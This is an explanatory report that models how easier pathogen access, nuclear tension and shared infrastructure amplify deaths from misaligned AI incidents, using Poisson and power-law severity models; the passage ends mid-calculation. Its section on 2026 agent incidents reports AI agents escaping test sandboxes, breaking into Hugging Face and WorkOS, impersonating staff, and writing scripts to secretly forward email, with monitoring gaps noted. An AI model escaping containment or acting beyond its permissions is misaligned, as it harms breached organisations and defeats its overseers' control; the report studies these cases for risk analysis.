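# How biological weapons, nuclear proliferation and interconnected systems can raise the harm from misaligned AI

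## What it means for one technology to make another's failures worse

When an AI system acts in ways that nobody intended, any harm it does depends partly on things other than AI. If pathogens become easier to obtain, more states acquire nuclear weapons, or more of daily life comes to depend on the same few networks of computers, power lines and suppliers, the same AI failure can kill more people. Researchers have written a great deal about each of these dangers alone and a fair amount about how AI might worsen them, but little about how these dangers worsen the failures of AI.

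The same AI failure could happen in two different worlds. In both, a research company's AI agent, which buys supplies and schedules work, escapes supervision for thirty-six hours. It keeps placing orders and interferes with other firms' computers to meet a target in ways its operators never intended. In the first world, firms that sell dangerous biological services check every customer in person, and hospitals, power companies and payment networks each have their own suppliers. The agent disables one hospital's systems, and ten people die. In the second world, the biological services are easier to access, and the hospitals, power companies and payment networks all depend on the same suppliers. The agent is no more capable or hostile there, and it is unsupervised for the same length of time.

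Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outage in the second world spreads through the shared suppliers and kills a hundred people instead of ten, and that one such escape in a thousand ends in the release of a pathogen that kills a million more. The expected number of deaths per escape is then 100 + 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,100, which is 110 times the 10 in the first world. The shared suppliers alone cause ten times as many deaths, and anyone can see this after a single incident. The other 1,000 expected deaths come from the pathogen release, which someone who watched fifty of these escapes would have a 95% chance of never seeing.

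### The terms

The agent in the example runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses, including agents that act through tools such as a web browser or a purchasing account. Misalignment means that an AI system has aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and from systemic risks, which arise from the way many AI systems fit into society. They add that most real cases will combine these causes. The distinction between misalignment and misuse still matters here, because a chatbot that gives a terrorist good advice on request is being misused but is not misaligned.

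A misalignment incident is one event in which misaligned behaviour causes harm outside the system. Its severity is the harm it does, measured in deaths unless an analyst states another measure. A risk process is a model of how often harmful events occur and how much harm each one does. It is stable if neither the rate of events nor the distribution of their severities changes over time. Ten million people could die in an average year under a stable process.

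An auxiliary risk is a danger from another technology or structure that can change the harm done by a misalignment incident. Examples are easier access to pathogens and a hospital network's dependence on a single supplier. Amplification measures the size of this effect as the ratio of expected harm with the auxiliary risk to expected harm without it. Analysts can also take the ratio of the rates of very large disasters with and without the risk, and this ratio may be quite different. In the invented example, the amplification of expected harm is 110.

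### Four relations that look alike

People say that AI and some other danger "interact" when they mean any of four things:

1. The other technology raises the harm from misaligned AI. The agent escapes as often as before, and more people die when it does.
2. AI raises the danger from the other technology. A language model helps someone who already wants to make a pathogen.
3. A common cause raises both. A confrontation between great powers hurries AI companies into releasing poorly tested systems and also puts nuclear forces on alert.
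4. Two disasters coincide. An AI failure and an unrelated epidemic fall in the same year.

Only the first is amplification in the sense used here, and it has the thinnest literature. Most published work is about what AI does to other dangers. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, gives an example in a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He reasons that very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but that language models enlarge the pool of people who could, which raises the chance that it contains one who would. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, also covers AI's effect on other hazards. It draws on 254 responses to an expert survey to identify ten of 302 catalogued hazards that could escalate into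 global catastrophe. Separately from those ten, it describes AI and climate change as processes that can create, modify or amplify other hazards.

An analyst cannot count a figure from that literature as an amplification. Ord's bioterrorist needs no misaligned AI, so the deaths he causes belong to a different process. The two directions can still affect each other. If AI tools make biological work easier for everybody, they also change the conditions in which a misaligned agent might later escape control, so a finding about the tools bears indirectly on what that agent could do.

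Common causes can also be mistaken for amplification, partly because of vocabulary. Grey and Segerie use "risk amplifiers" for competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures, which they say make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. A race between companies may well do that, but partly by causing more incidents, whereas amplification here means the harm that the outside world adds to incidents that would have happened anyway. The correlations that common causes create need to be calculated separately.

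In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord calculated that two unrelated events, each with a one in 100 chance of happening, have a one in 10,000 chance of both happening. Fear of such "double catastrophes" is therefore hard to justify unless the events are correlated. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suspected that people find these stories convincing because each added detail makes them more vivid, even though it can only make them less probable. Ord thought Wiblin could well be right.

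That objection applies fully to coincidence but only partly to amplification. In the two-worlds example, the pathogen gets out because the agent got out, so the chance of an escape should be multiplied by the pathway probability (the chance that a given incident comes to involve the pathogen), not by the chance of an unrelated epidemic in the same year. If the chance of an escape is one in a hundred and the pathway probability is one in ten, the joint chance is one in a thousand, ten times Ord's figure for coincidence. The true pathway probability may not be anywhere near one in ten, and Wiblin's suspicion still applies because a pathway with five steps needs all five, which a good story makes easy to forget.

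### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The idea that the surroundings decide how bad a disaster becomes is much older than worries about AI. Disaster researchers divide risk into three parts, and Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, carried the division over to threats to human survival:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness in human systems that makes them succumb to it, and exposure is where the two meet. The authors give the example of an earthquake, which threatens a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings and institutions cannot withstand a shock of that size. They also cite historical studies of collapse in which small shocks brought down societies that were already fragile. Their modern examples of vulnerability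 include centralised, uniform electricity grids, security flaws in computer chips that everybody uses, and nuclear forces kept ready to launch in response to fallible warning systems.

In these terms, the misaligned agent is the hazard, and an auxiliary risk mostly changes vulnerability or exposure. The fit is not exact, because a pathogen that an agent helps to release is a second hazard, to which people are vulnerable in different ways. As it stands, the formula is more useful as a reminder to consider hazard, vulnerability and exposure than for calculating risk, since it has no units and nobody has shown that doubling "vulnerability" doubles deaths.

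Liu and colleagues also allow an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around Earth uninhabitable. A misaligned AI that could kill everyone unaided would be another such hazard. Easier access to pathogens could not raise its death toll, so the amplification would be 1. Auxiliary risks matter most for serious but limited failures, where the world's weaknesses allow more harm than the AI could do alone.

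### Risk factors

Ord's notion of an existential risk factor offers a way to measure how much one danger worsens others. A risk factor raises the total existential risk, whether or not it could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. Ord measures a factor by asking how much the total risk would fall if it were removed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the total for the coming century at one in six and guessed that a guarantee against war between great powers would remove about a tenth of it. That reduction is somewhat more than one percentage point, much more than the whole risk he assigned to asteroids. For climate change as a risk factor, he guessed between 0.1% and 1%. He offered all these figures as rough personal judgements, not measurements.

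To measure amplification, the analyst uses Ord's thought experiment, imagining that the auxiliary risk is removed and everything else stays the same, and compares the harm from misaligned AI with and without that risk. Amplification is narrower than Ord's measure because it counts only harm from misaligned AI, but it also covers disasters far short of extinction.

Two of Ord's warnings apply here. The first is that risk factors overlap, so their contributions need not add up to the total. If a thousand deaths require both an obtainable pathogen and a failing hospital network, removing either one prevents all thousand, and an analyst who gives both full credit counts two thousand lives saved when only a thousand were at stake. The second is that a large proportional increase in a tiny risk can still add very little risk. Ord considered a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that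 would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten, which raises the pandemic risk by 45% on average. He put the original risk of extinction from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 a century, so the increase is less than half of one in 10,000. Raising a risk of one in a hundred by a tenth would add more than twenty times as much.

### Risks that last and risks that pass

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which poses a further problem for this kind of model. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a state risk comes from being in some condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and its total does not generally depend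 on how long the transition takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has since compared developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Every further pull of the trigger adds danger, whereas a patient who survives the operation does not face it again every year.

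A model with a constant yearly rate of AI disaster assumes that the danger never ends. Suppose the danger is actually limited to a single five-year transition with a 10% total chance of catastrophe. Spreading that risk evenly over the five years gives a rate of about 2.1% a year. Over fifty years, that rate gives a 65% chance of catastrophe, even though a world that survives the first five years is out of danger.

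The error also distorts the estimate of amplification. If dangerous biological services become easy to reach in year six and make AI failures ten times as deadly from then on, the constant-rate model amplifies forty-five of the fifty years, and the average amplification is 9.1. If the danger from AI was over by year five, the amplification is 1. For a step risk, the only pathogens, arsenals and shared suppliers that count are those in place during the transition. These auxiliary risks mostly behave like state risks, lasting as long as the arsenals and the dependence do, so the timing of the overlap can matter more than anything else in the model.

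A constant rate is still useful for smaller failures. Bostrom's operation is the arrival of superintelligence, a much larger event than the incident with the agent that got loose for thirty-six hours. Failures of that smaller size can recur for as long as companies keep such agents in service, which makes them a state risk. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database, a public register, holds more than a thousand cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The register mixes misalignment with bias, misuse and malfunction, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of misalignment incidents, but it does show that AI harms recur. A yearly rate is sensible for recurring incidents over a short period, while any one-time transition should have its own probability.

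### Why hold the misalignment process fixed

A model can isolate the harm that comes from outside AI by holding the misalignment process fixed and changing only the auxiliary risk. Real AI systems are changing quickly, but if the model changed both at once, their effects would be hard to separate. Suppose that deaths from misaligned AI rise sixfold over some period while the number of incidents triples. Deaths per incident have doubled, perhaps because the world became twice as fragile, or perhaps because the newer systems were twice as damaging in themselves. The total number of deaths is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

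There is a practical gain as well. Let λ be the number of incidents a year, *m* the average deaths per incident without the auxiliary risk, and *m′* the average with it. The amplification of expected harm is

λ*m′* / λ*m* = *m′* / *m*

and λ drops out. That is fortunate, because the rate of serious misalignment incidents is among the least certain numbers in the field. In the two-worlds example the amplification is 110 whether there are two escapes a year or two hundred. The expected deaths are another matter: 2,200 a year in one case and 220,000 in the other. Anyone who wants to know how many people are in danger still needs λ.

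The cancellation works only if the auxiliary risk does not change λ. If rivalry between nuclear states also pushes companies to release agents sooner, incidents become more frequent, and that increase should be counted under common causes. The AI's abilities must also stay fixed. A weak agent may have almost no chance of using easy access to biological services to cause a disaster, while a stronger one may have a real chance, so an amplification calculated for the weak agent is of little use in assessing the stronger one.

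The method compares two worlds at the same moment, so it does not depend on misalignment incidents arriving at a steady rate. Whether they do is an empirical question. To forecast how one world would change between two dates, an analyst would also have to let the AI systems change.

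## Setting up the misalignment process on its own

To measure what an auxiliary risk adds, an analyst first needs a baseline for how often misaligned AI causes harm, and how much, when nothing else makes it worse. Insurers have long used a suitable model for fires and storms, in which accidents happen at random times, each causes a loss of random size, and the total harm is the sum of the losses.

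### Building the baseline

The analyst first chooses a measure of harm. The same incidents can rank differently by deaths, financial cost or number of computers breached, since an agent that copies a company's customer records may cost millions and kill nobody. Deaths are convenient here because pathogens, nuclear war and failing hospitals all kill people, so one scale covers every auxiliary risk. But a death count leaves out most of what misaligned AI systems have done so far. The analyst also sets a minimum severity, *z*₀, and excludes incidents below it.

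The simplest model of incidents is a Poisson process. Incidents occur independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year, and are equally likely in any week. The expected number in *T* years is λ*T*, and the chance of none is exp(−λ*T*). If λ is 1, then 37% of years have no incidents and 26% have two or more, so a year with several incidents can follow a year with none even if the rate hasn't changed.

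Disasters vary in size far more than people's heights do. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but one epidemic can kill a thousand times as many people as another. A distribution that allows for such extremes is called heavy-tailed, and the simplest is the Pareto distribution, or power law. The chance that an incident's severity *Z* exceeds some size *z* is

P(*Z* > *z*) = (*z*₀/*z*)^α

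where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 2, they are a hundred times as rare.

When *N* incidents occur, the total harm is *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* equal to *N*. Statisticians call this a compound Poisson process, because both the number of terms and the size of each one are random. Multiplying the rate of incidents by the chance that one exceeds *z* gives the exceedance rate:

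Λ(*z*) = λ(*z*₀/*z*)^α

Incidents above any given size also form a Poisson process, so the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − exp(−Λ*T*).

This example uses an invented baseline of one incident a year that kills at least ten people, with α set to 1. Incidents that kill at least a thousand then occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, which gives a 39% chance of at least one in fifty years. Incidents that kill at least a million occur at a rate of 1 × 10/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years, which gives a 0.05% chance of at least one in fifty years.

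The problem with this baseline is that its average severity is infinite. Incidents that kill between 10 and 100 people add about 23 deaths to the average, those that kill between 100 and 1,000 add another 23, and so on without limit. No incident can kill more people than there are, so the analyst has to cap severity at the world's population. With a cap of eight billion, the average is 10 × (1 + ln(8 × 10⁹/10)), or about 215 deaths per incident.

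An analyst can apply the cap in two ways. The first is to treat every draw above eight billion as eight billion, which gives the average of 215 and leaves a chance of about one in 800 million a year that everybody dies. The second is to discard those draws and draw again, which gives a similar average of about 205 but assumes that extinction is impossible. The cap also limits how far an auxiliary risk can amplify the largest incidents.

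Even with the cap, the average is a poor guide to what people would see. The baseline produces 10,750 expected deaths over fifty years, but in half of all fifty-year periods the worst single incident kills fewer than about 720 people. A few periods with enormous disasters account for much of the average. People living through an ordinary period would think the baseline was far too pessimistic, even though it might be right.

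### How much depends on the tail

The exponent α can matter more than any other input. In the following figures, only α changes, while the rate stays at one incident a year and the minimum at ten deaths.

| Tail exponent α | Incidents that kill at least a million | Expected deaths per incident, with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one in about 316 years | about 566,000 |
| 1 | one in 100,000 years | about 215 |
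| 1.5 | one in about 32 million years | about 30 |

A tenfold error in λ would change the rate of million-death incidents only tenfold. Moving α by a half changes it more than three-hundredfold.

History gives some reason to try α = 1 first. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. He puts the rate for events that kill 10% at about 0.002 a year, so frequency falls roughly as 1/size, which corresponds to an exponent of α = 1.

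The fit is rough at both ends. Extending the line downwards predicts 0.2 events a year that kill 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counts only 0.08. At the upper end, a rate of 0.002 a year is about one event in five centuries, which is very little data for fitting a line. Steinhardt also thinks it very likely that the records miss many earlier catastrophes.

Two distributions with the same slope can also differ in how often events of a given size occur. An event that kills 1% of today's population would kill 80 million people. Such an event occurs once every eight million years in the invented baseline, but about once every fifty years in Steinhardt's record.

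Extending a line like this to disasters larger than any on record is much harder to defend, and doing so for war has produced wildly different answers. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Vasco Grilo used estimates of conflict deaths for every year from 1400 to 2000. He corrected for lost records with guesses from Peter Brecke, who collected the data and warned that his guesses were barely better than wild ones. In the worst year, conflict killed just under 1% of the world's population, so estimating the chance of extinction means extrapolating to a share of deaths about a hundred times larger than any in the data.

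Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years. Across these fits, the median extinction probability was zero and the 95th percentile was about 5% a year. He rejects the higher figure as absurd, because at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

The result also depends on how many years Grilo fits. Stephen Clare earlier estimated the risk of extinction from war by fitting a power law to a record that starts in 1816, and Grilo converts his estimate to 0.0124% a year. Grilo gets a similar figure when he fits a power law to the deadlier half of the years in his own data. When he fits only the 32 deadliest years, the figure drops to about nine in a trillion, some 14 million times lower than Clare's.

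Grilo trusts the lower figure. He argues that the deadliest years are the best guide to still deadlier ones, and that the probability of higher death tolls falls steeply once a year's deaths pass about 0.1% of humanity. But 32 years is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller because a long war accounts for several of the years. The worst years come from the Thirty Years' War, three centuries before nuclear weapons existed. Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout the six centuries he studied and the probability still falls steeply. That is a reasonable argument about cannon and machine guns, but it is less convincing for nuclear weapons, which armies have used in only one war.

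Neither figure is a very reliable forecast. A power law for deaths must break down at some point, and we can't tell from a record that stops at 1% of humanity whether that happens at 2% or at 90%. But a baseline for AI can still be useful without extending that far. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, well within the range of past wars and epidemics.

It is not within the range of past AI incidents, however. No dataset shows that these incidents follow Steinhardt's 1/size line or the steeper fall that Grilo finds among the deadliest years of conflict. The exponent of 1 is chosen for convenience, so an analyst who uses it should rerun the model with 0.5 and 1.5 and report any conclusion that changes. Analysts could instead derive the large severities from explicit scenarios, but those scenarios would need their own evidence.

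### Whether the process is stable

The baseline also treats the process as stable, which is plausible for the older catastrophes. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900, and neither could reject a constant rate. With so few events, though, such tests would detect only large changes. He also notes that famines and major wars have been far rarer since about 1950 than in the half-century before.

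AI is likely to behave differently because people are using much more of it. The rate of incidents, λ, is the number of uses a year multiplied by the chance that a use leads to an incident. If use doubles and that chance stays the same, λ doubles, even though the AI system has not changed.

The same arithmetic means that a test can miss a failure which later becomes routine. A failure that happens once in a million requests has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of a thousand. Over a million requests the chance is 63%, and over ten million the failure is practically certain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended this to the realistic case in which some requests are much riskier than others. If request *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of drawing out a given bad behaviour, then the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

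1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment is more likely to include them. To predict how high those probabilities will get, Jones and colleagues estimate *p* for every request in a small test and convert the ten highest values into scores using −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they can extend the line to deployments much larger than the test.

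The experiments covered behaviours such as giving out dangerous chemical information and taking actions to gain power. In the misuse cases, 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, and a forecast based on ten data points can be badly off. It also predicts behaviour rather than deaths, which depend on several further steps. Still, the experiments are good evidence that an unchanged model will show more kinds of failure as more people use it.

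Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. The two billion figure is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

Growth like this can make a constant-rate forecast far too low. Suppose that λ starts at one incident a year and doubles every year along with use. After five years there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 expected incidents instead of 5. In the invented baseline, the chance of at least one that kills a thousand people rises from 5% to 27%. The rate stays constant if reliability improves as fast as use grows. In this example, better engineering would have to halve the chance of an incident per use each year to keep λ at 1.

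Some evidence on that race comes from insurers, who have to price it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July paper on insuring AI agents, cites published benchmarks on which successive models have become more helpful, honest and harmless. That should mean fewer failures per use. The paper also reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and that consistency and robustness are improving more slowly than capability.

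The paper's more worrying claim is that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse. In 2022 a typical failure was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the tail is thickening. They may be right, but a growing number of incidents would produce the same pattern, because the more draws are taken from a heavy-tailed distribution, the larger the largest is likely to be. In the baseline, ten times as many incidents make the typical worst incident ten times as deadly, even if the distribution of *Z* stays the same. To show that severity itself has shifted, an analyst would have to compare ordinary incidents as well as record ones.

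### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into systems they had no permission to enter. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators at Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and believe the intruders were looking for solutions to the test. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, and the only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

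TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to real organisations. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs in a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

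Similar events continued in the autumn:

- In late October an agent took customer records from WorkOS, a software company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) relays the company's account, in which a security researcher came forward and said that the agent had escaped from his or her tests.
- Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, during another organisation's alignment tests, in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. They reached no private data.
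- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, so this was a near miss and not a misalignment incident in the sense used here.

These cases show that misaligned behaviour can cause harm outside the system, which was conjecture for many years. They do not give a value for λ, and even the number of cases is unclear. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular, which runs tests for AI developers, regards breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue. Irregular told all four companies in late July, and they disclosed it separately over the following weeks. Counting announcements would therefore give four incidents, while counting causes would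 give one.

A Poisson process assumes that events arrive independently, so the second count is better, with the harm at all the affected organisations added into a single severity. The British tests show similar clustering on a small scale. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. If the actions had fallen at random across all the runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. Some runs were evidently much more likely than others to produce unsanctioned actions, perhaps because of the task or the model.

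The count is even less reliable because companies may not disclose every incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, and cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI's spokesman told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. If the state is right, a rate calculated from public reports would have been too low by a factor of about three, even for a company that had begun to publish its incidents.

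Incidents can appear to rise when a developer starts publishing reports of them. On 16 September OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. A plot of reports by date would show a jump that month even if the models' behaviour had not changed. Outsiders find other cases by chance or by searching. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public collection of unexpected activity by AI agents online, includes a case in which nobody has identified the model or its operator. If the researcher in the WorkOS case had kept quiet, the theft might have been mistaken for an ordinary crime.

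Even a perfect count of failures would be hard to interpret without knowing how many test runs OpenAI carried out, how long they lasted and which models they involved. Eighty failures would be alarming in a thousand runs but remarkably few in ten million, given that the systems were under deliberate strain. NPR reports that California has complained that the company has supplied little information beyond the total.

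The British study does report the total number of runs, and unauthorised actions occurred in 8% of them, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 15%. This rate applies only to those tests, because most agents do nothing like the work in the study. Applying it to two billion agents with one task each would give a meaningless figure of about 160 million unauthorised actions.

Cybersecurity tests push the rate above that of ordinary use because testers ask the agents to break into things and often remove safeguards that the public version has. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said that the main model in the July attack was an internal one with reduced safeguards. In some of the year's other cases, according to TechRadar, testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left a route to the real internet open. If a model attacks a real company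 that it believes is simulated, it causes harm, but it is debatable whether the model or the test is at fault.

Other differences, however, make deployment riskier than testing. Developers can watch a test closely and stop it, while customers may leave an agent running for days with access to email, money and other people's data. Supervision had gaps even in testing. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI lost control in July and found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. After OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI's monitors detected the escape within minutes, but by the state's account, as reported by IBTimes UK, the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

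That sequence is itself some evidence against a stable rate. Developers respond to an incident by changing their safeguards, and they keep deploying more capable models behind the new safeguards, so the conditions that produced one incident seldom last until the next. Comparing two worlds at the same moment avoids this problem, but forecasting over several years would require a rate that changes with time, λ(*t*), instead of a fixed λ.

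The agent incidents provide almost no evidence about severity, because none of the accounts reports a death and the baseline counts only incidents that kill at least ten people. The absence of deaths wouldn't refute the baseline either. When λ is 1, the chance of no such incident is 37% over one year. It falls to 5% only over three years, and the AI systems in use will have changed long before then.

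## Deciding where another technology enters the model

Easier access to pathogens can raise the death toll from misaligned AI by making a very few failures enormously worse, whereas hospitals' dependence on one supplier can raise it by making many ordinary failures somewhat worse. An analyst who models both in the same way can be badly wrong about incidents that kill a hundred million people, even if the model is accurate for incidents that kill a thousand.

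### Four entry points

An auxiliary risk can enter the baseline at any of four points.

| Entry point | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate (λ) | Incidents happen more often | Hospitals let agents control more equipment, so errors that used to be harmless now kill patients |
| Scale (*m*) | Every incident kills *m* times as many people | Ten hospitals come to share one supplier, so each failure reaches ten times as many patients |
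| Tail (α) or cap | The largest incidents become more common or larger | Pathogens become easier to obtain, so a few incidents turn into epidemics |
| Response and recovery | Society is more likely to fail to contain the damage or to rebuild | A nuclear confrontation stops governments from cooperating during an epidemic |

Only a change in λ breaks the assumption that incidents arrive at a stable rate. In the baseline, each incident has a date and, separately, a severity. The other three entry points affect how many people die or what happens afterwards, so an AI system that fails once a year still fails once a year. Disasters of a given size can become more frequent all the same. When an auxiliary risk multiplies every severity by *m*, the exceedance rate becomes

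Λ(*z*) = λ(*mz*₀/*z*)^α

A higher λ, a higher *m* or a lower α each produces more million-death disasters, so someone who counted only those disasters might wrongly conclude that AI systems were failing more often.

The minimum severity can also make λ appear to rise when only severities have risen. The baseline leaves out incidents that kill fewer than ten people. If severities rise tenfold, an incident that would have killed three people kills thirty and enters the count. The analyst can avoid this by counting only incidents that would have killed at least ten people without the increase. The rest are still too small to affect the rate of million-death disasters.

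Raising the cap on deaths makes larger incidents possible, and the amplification ratio for those incidents has no finite value because their baseline frequency is zero. Suppose hospitals and power companies are so separate that no incident can kill more than 100,000 people. The baseline average is then 102 deaths per incident. If the systems become so connected that the only limit is the world's population, the average rises to 215, an amplification of about 2.1. Incidents that kill a million people go from impossible to happening once in 100,000 years.

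Recovery needs a place of its own because a death toll does not show whether the survivors can rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the chance *p* of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the chance *Q* that, once it has happened, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence over its future. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then

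*p*(1 − *Q*)

They give no values for either quantity. With an invented *p* of 1% and *Q* of 95%, the chance of permanent loss is 0.05%. If a nuclear confrontation lowers *Q* to 90%, that chance doubles to 0.1%, although the catastrophe is no more likely. They also use a separate term for permanent losses that involve no catastrophe, such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, because a count of deaths would miss these losses.

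*Q* can be misleading on its own. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a safeguard may mainly prevent catastrophes from which people would have recovered. Suppose 10 of 100 catastrophes are beyond recovery, and a safeguard prevents 60 of the recoverable ones and 2 of the others. Of the 38 that remain, 8 are beyond recovery, so the share beyond recovery has risen from 10% to 21% even though the safeguard prevented catastrophes of both kinds. Analysts can also count the same deaths twice. If the severity figure already includes people who died because hospitals couldn't respond, the recovery term should cover only whether the survivors can rebuild.

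### Scale or tail

Multiplying every severity in the baseline by 10 raises the rate of million-death incidents tenfold, and so does lowering α from 1 to 0.8. The two changes give different rates for incidents of almost any other size.

| | Baseline | Severity × 10 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the median incident | 20 | 200 | 24 |
| Yearly rate, at least 1,000 deaths | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
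| Yearly rate, at least 1 million | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Yearly rate, at least 100 million | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Expected deaths per incident, with the cap | 215 | 1,920 | 2,980 |

Changing the scale produces four times as many incidents as changing the tail at a thousand deaths, but fewer than half as many at a hundred million. Changing the scale multiplies expected deaths by about 9, which the cap keeps below 10, and changing the tail multiplies them by about 14.

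The tenfold rise from scale also depends on α being 1. Multiplying severities by *m* multiplies the exceedance rate by *m*^α, so a tenfold rise in severity gives only 3.2 times as many million-death incidents when α is 0.5, but 32 times as many when α is 1.5. The amplification is larger when the baseline has fewer large disasters.

Nobody will observe enough million-death incidents to tell whether every severity has risen tenfold or α has fallen to 0.8, but a handful of ordinary incidents would be enough. If every severity has risen tenfold, no incident in the count kills fewer than 100 people, whereas 84% still do if α has fallen to 0.8.

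Telling whether the tail has changed at all is much harder, because in the original baseline 90% of incidents kill fewer than 100 people. The standard error of an estimate of α from *n* incidents is about α/√*n*. An analyst therefore needs about 100 incidents, or a century of data at one incident a year, to bring the standard error down to 0.1, which is half the difference between 1 and 0.8.

Even the easy comparison fails if the auxiliary risk affects only some incidents, as a pathogen probably would. Suppose one incident in eleven becomes 100 times as deadly and the other ten don't change. With α at 1, the rates above a thousand deaths are the same as if every incident had become ten times as deadly, since (100 + 10)/11 = 10. But the median incident kills only 22 people, so someone watching ordinary incidents would think almost nothing had changed.

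Statisticians have looked for the same kinds of change in thefts of personal data, which have a longer record. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) reports that the frequency of large breaches had been stable since 2007, while their sizes had an extremely heavy tail. Earlier estimates of the tail exponent α were near 0.7. At that value, the largest breach should be about 43% as large as all the others combined.

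*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that breaches above a million identities had grown significantly faster than those above ten thousand. If sizes follow a power law, a change in λ or *m* alone affects both groups equally, so the difference suggests a change in the tail. The data were not enough to determine whether breach sizes have a cap. For hacking since 2014, distributions with and without a maximum size fitted the largest breaches equally well, even though the record includes breaches of more than a billion identities.

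### When the auxiliary risk keeps growing

In these examples *m* jumps once and then stays put, but dependence on shared systems is more likely to build up over decades. Suppose *m* starts at 1 and grows continuously at 10% a year, so that after *t* years it is e^(0.1*t*). In the baseline with α = 1, the expected number of million-death incidents over thirty years is the integral of 10⁻⁵ × e^(0.1*t*) from 0 to 30:

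10⁻⁵ × (e³ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 0.0019

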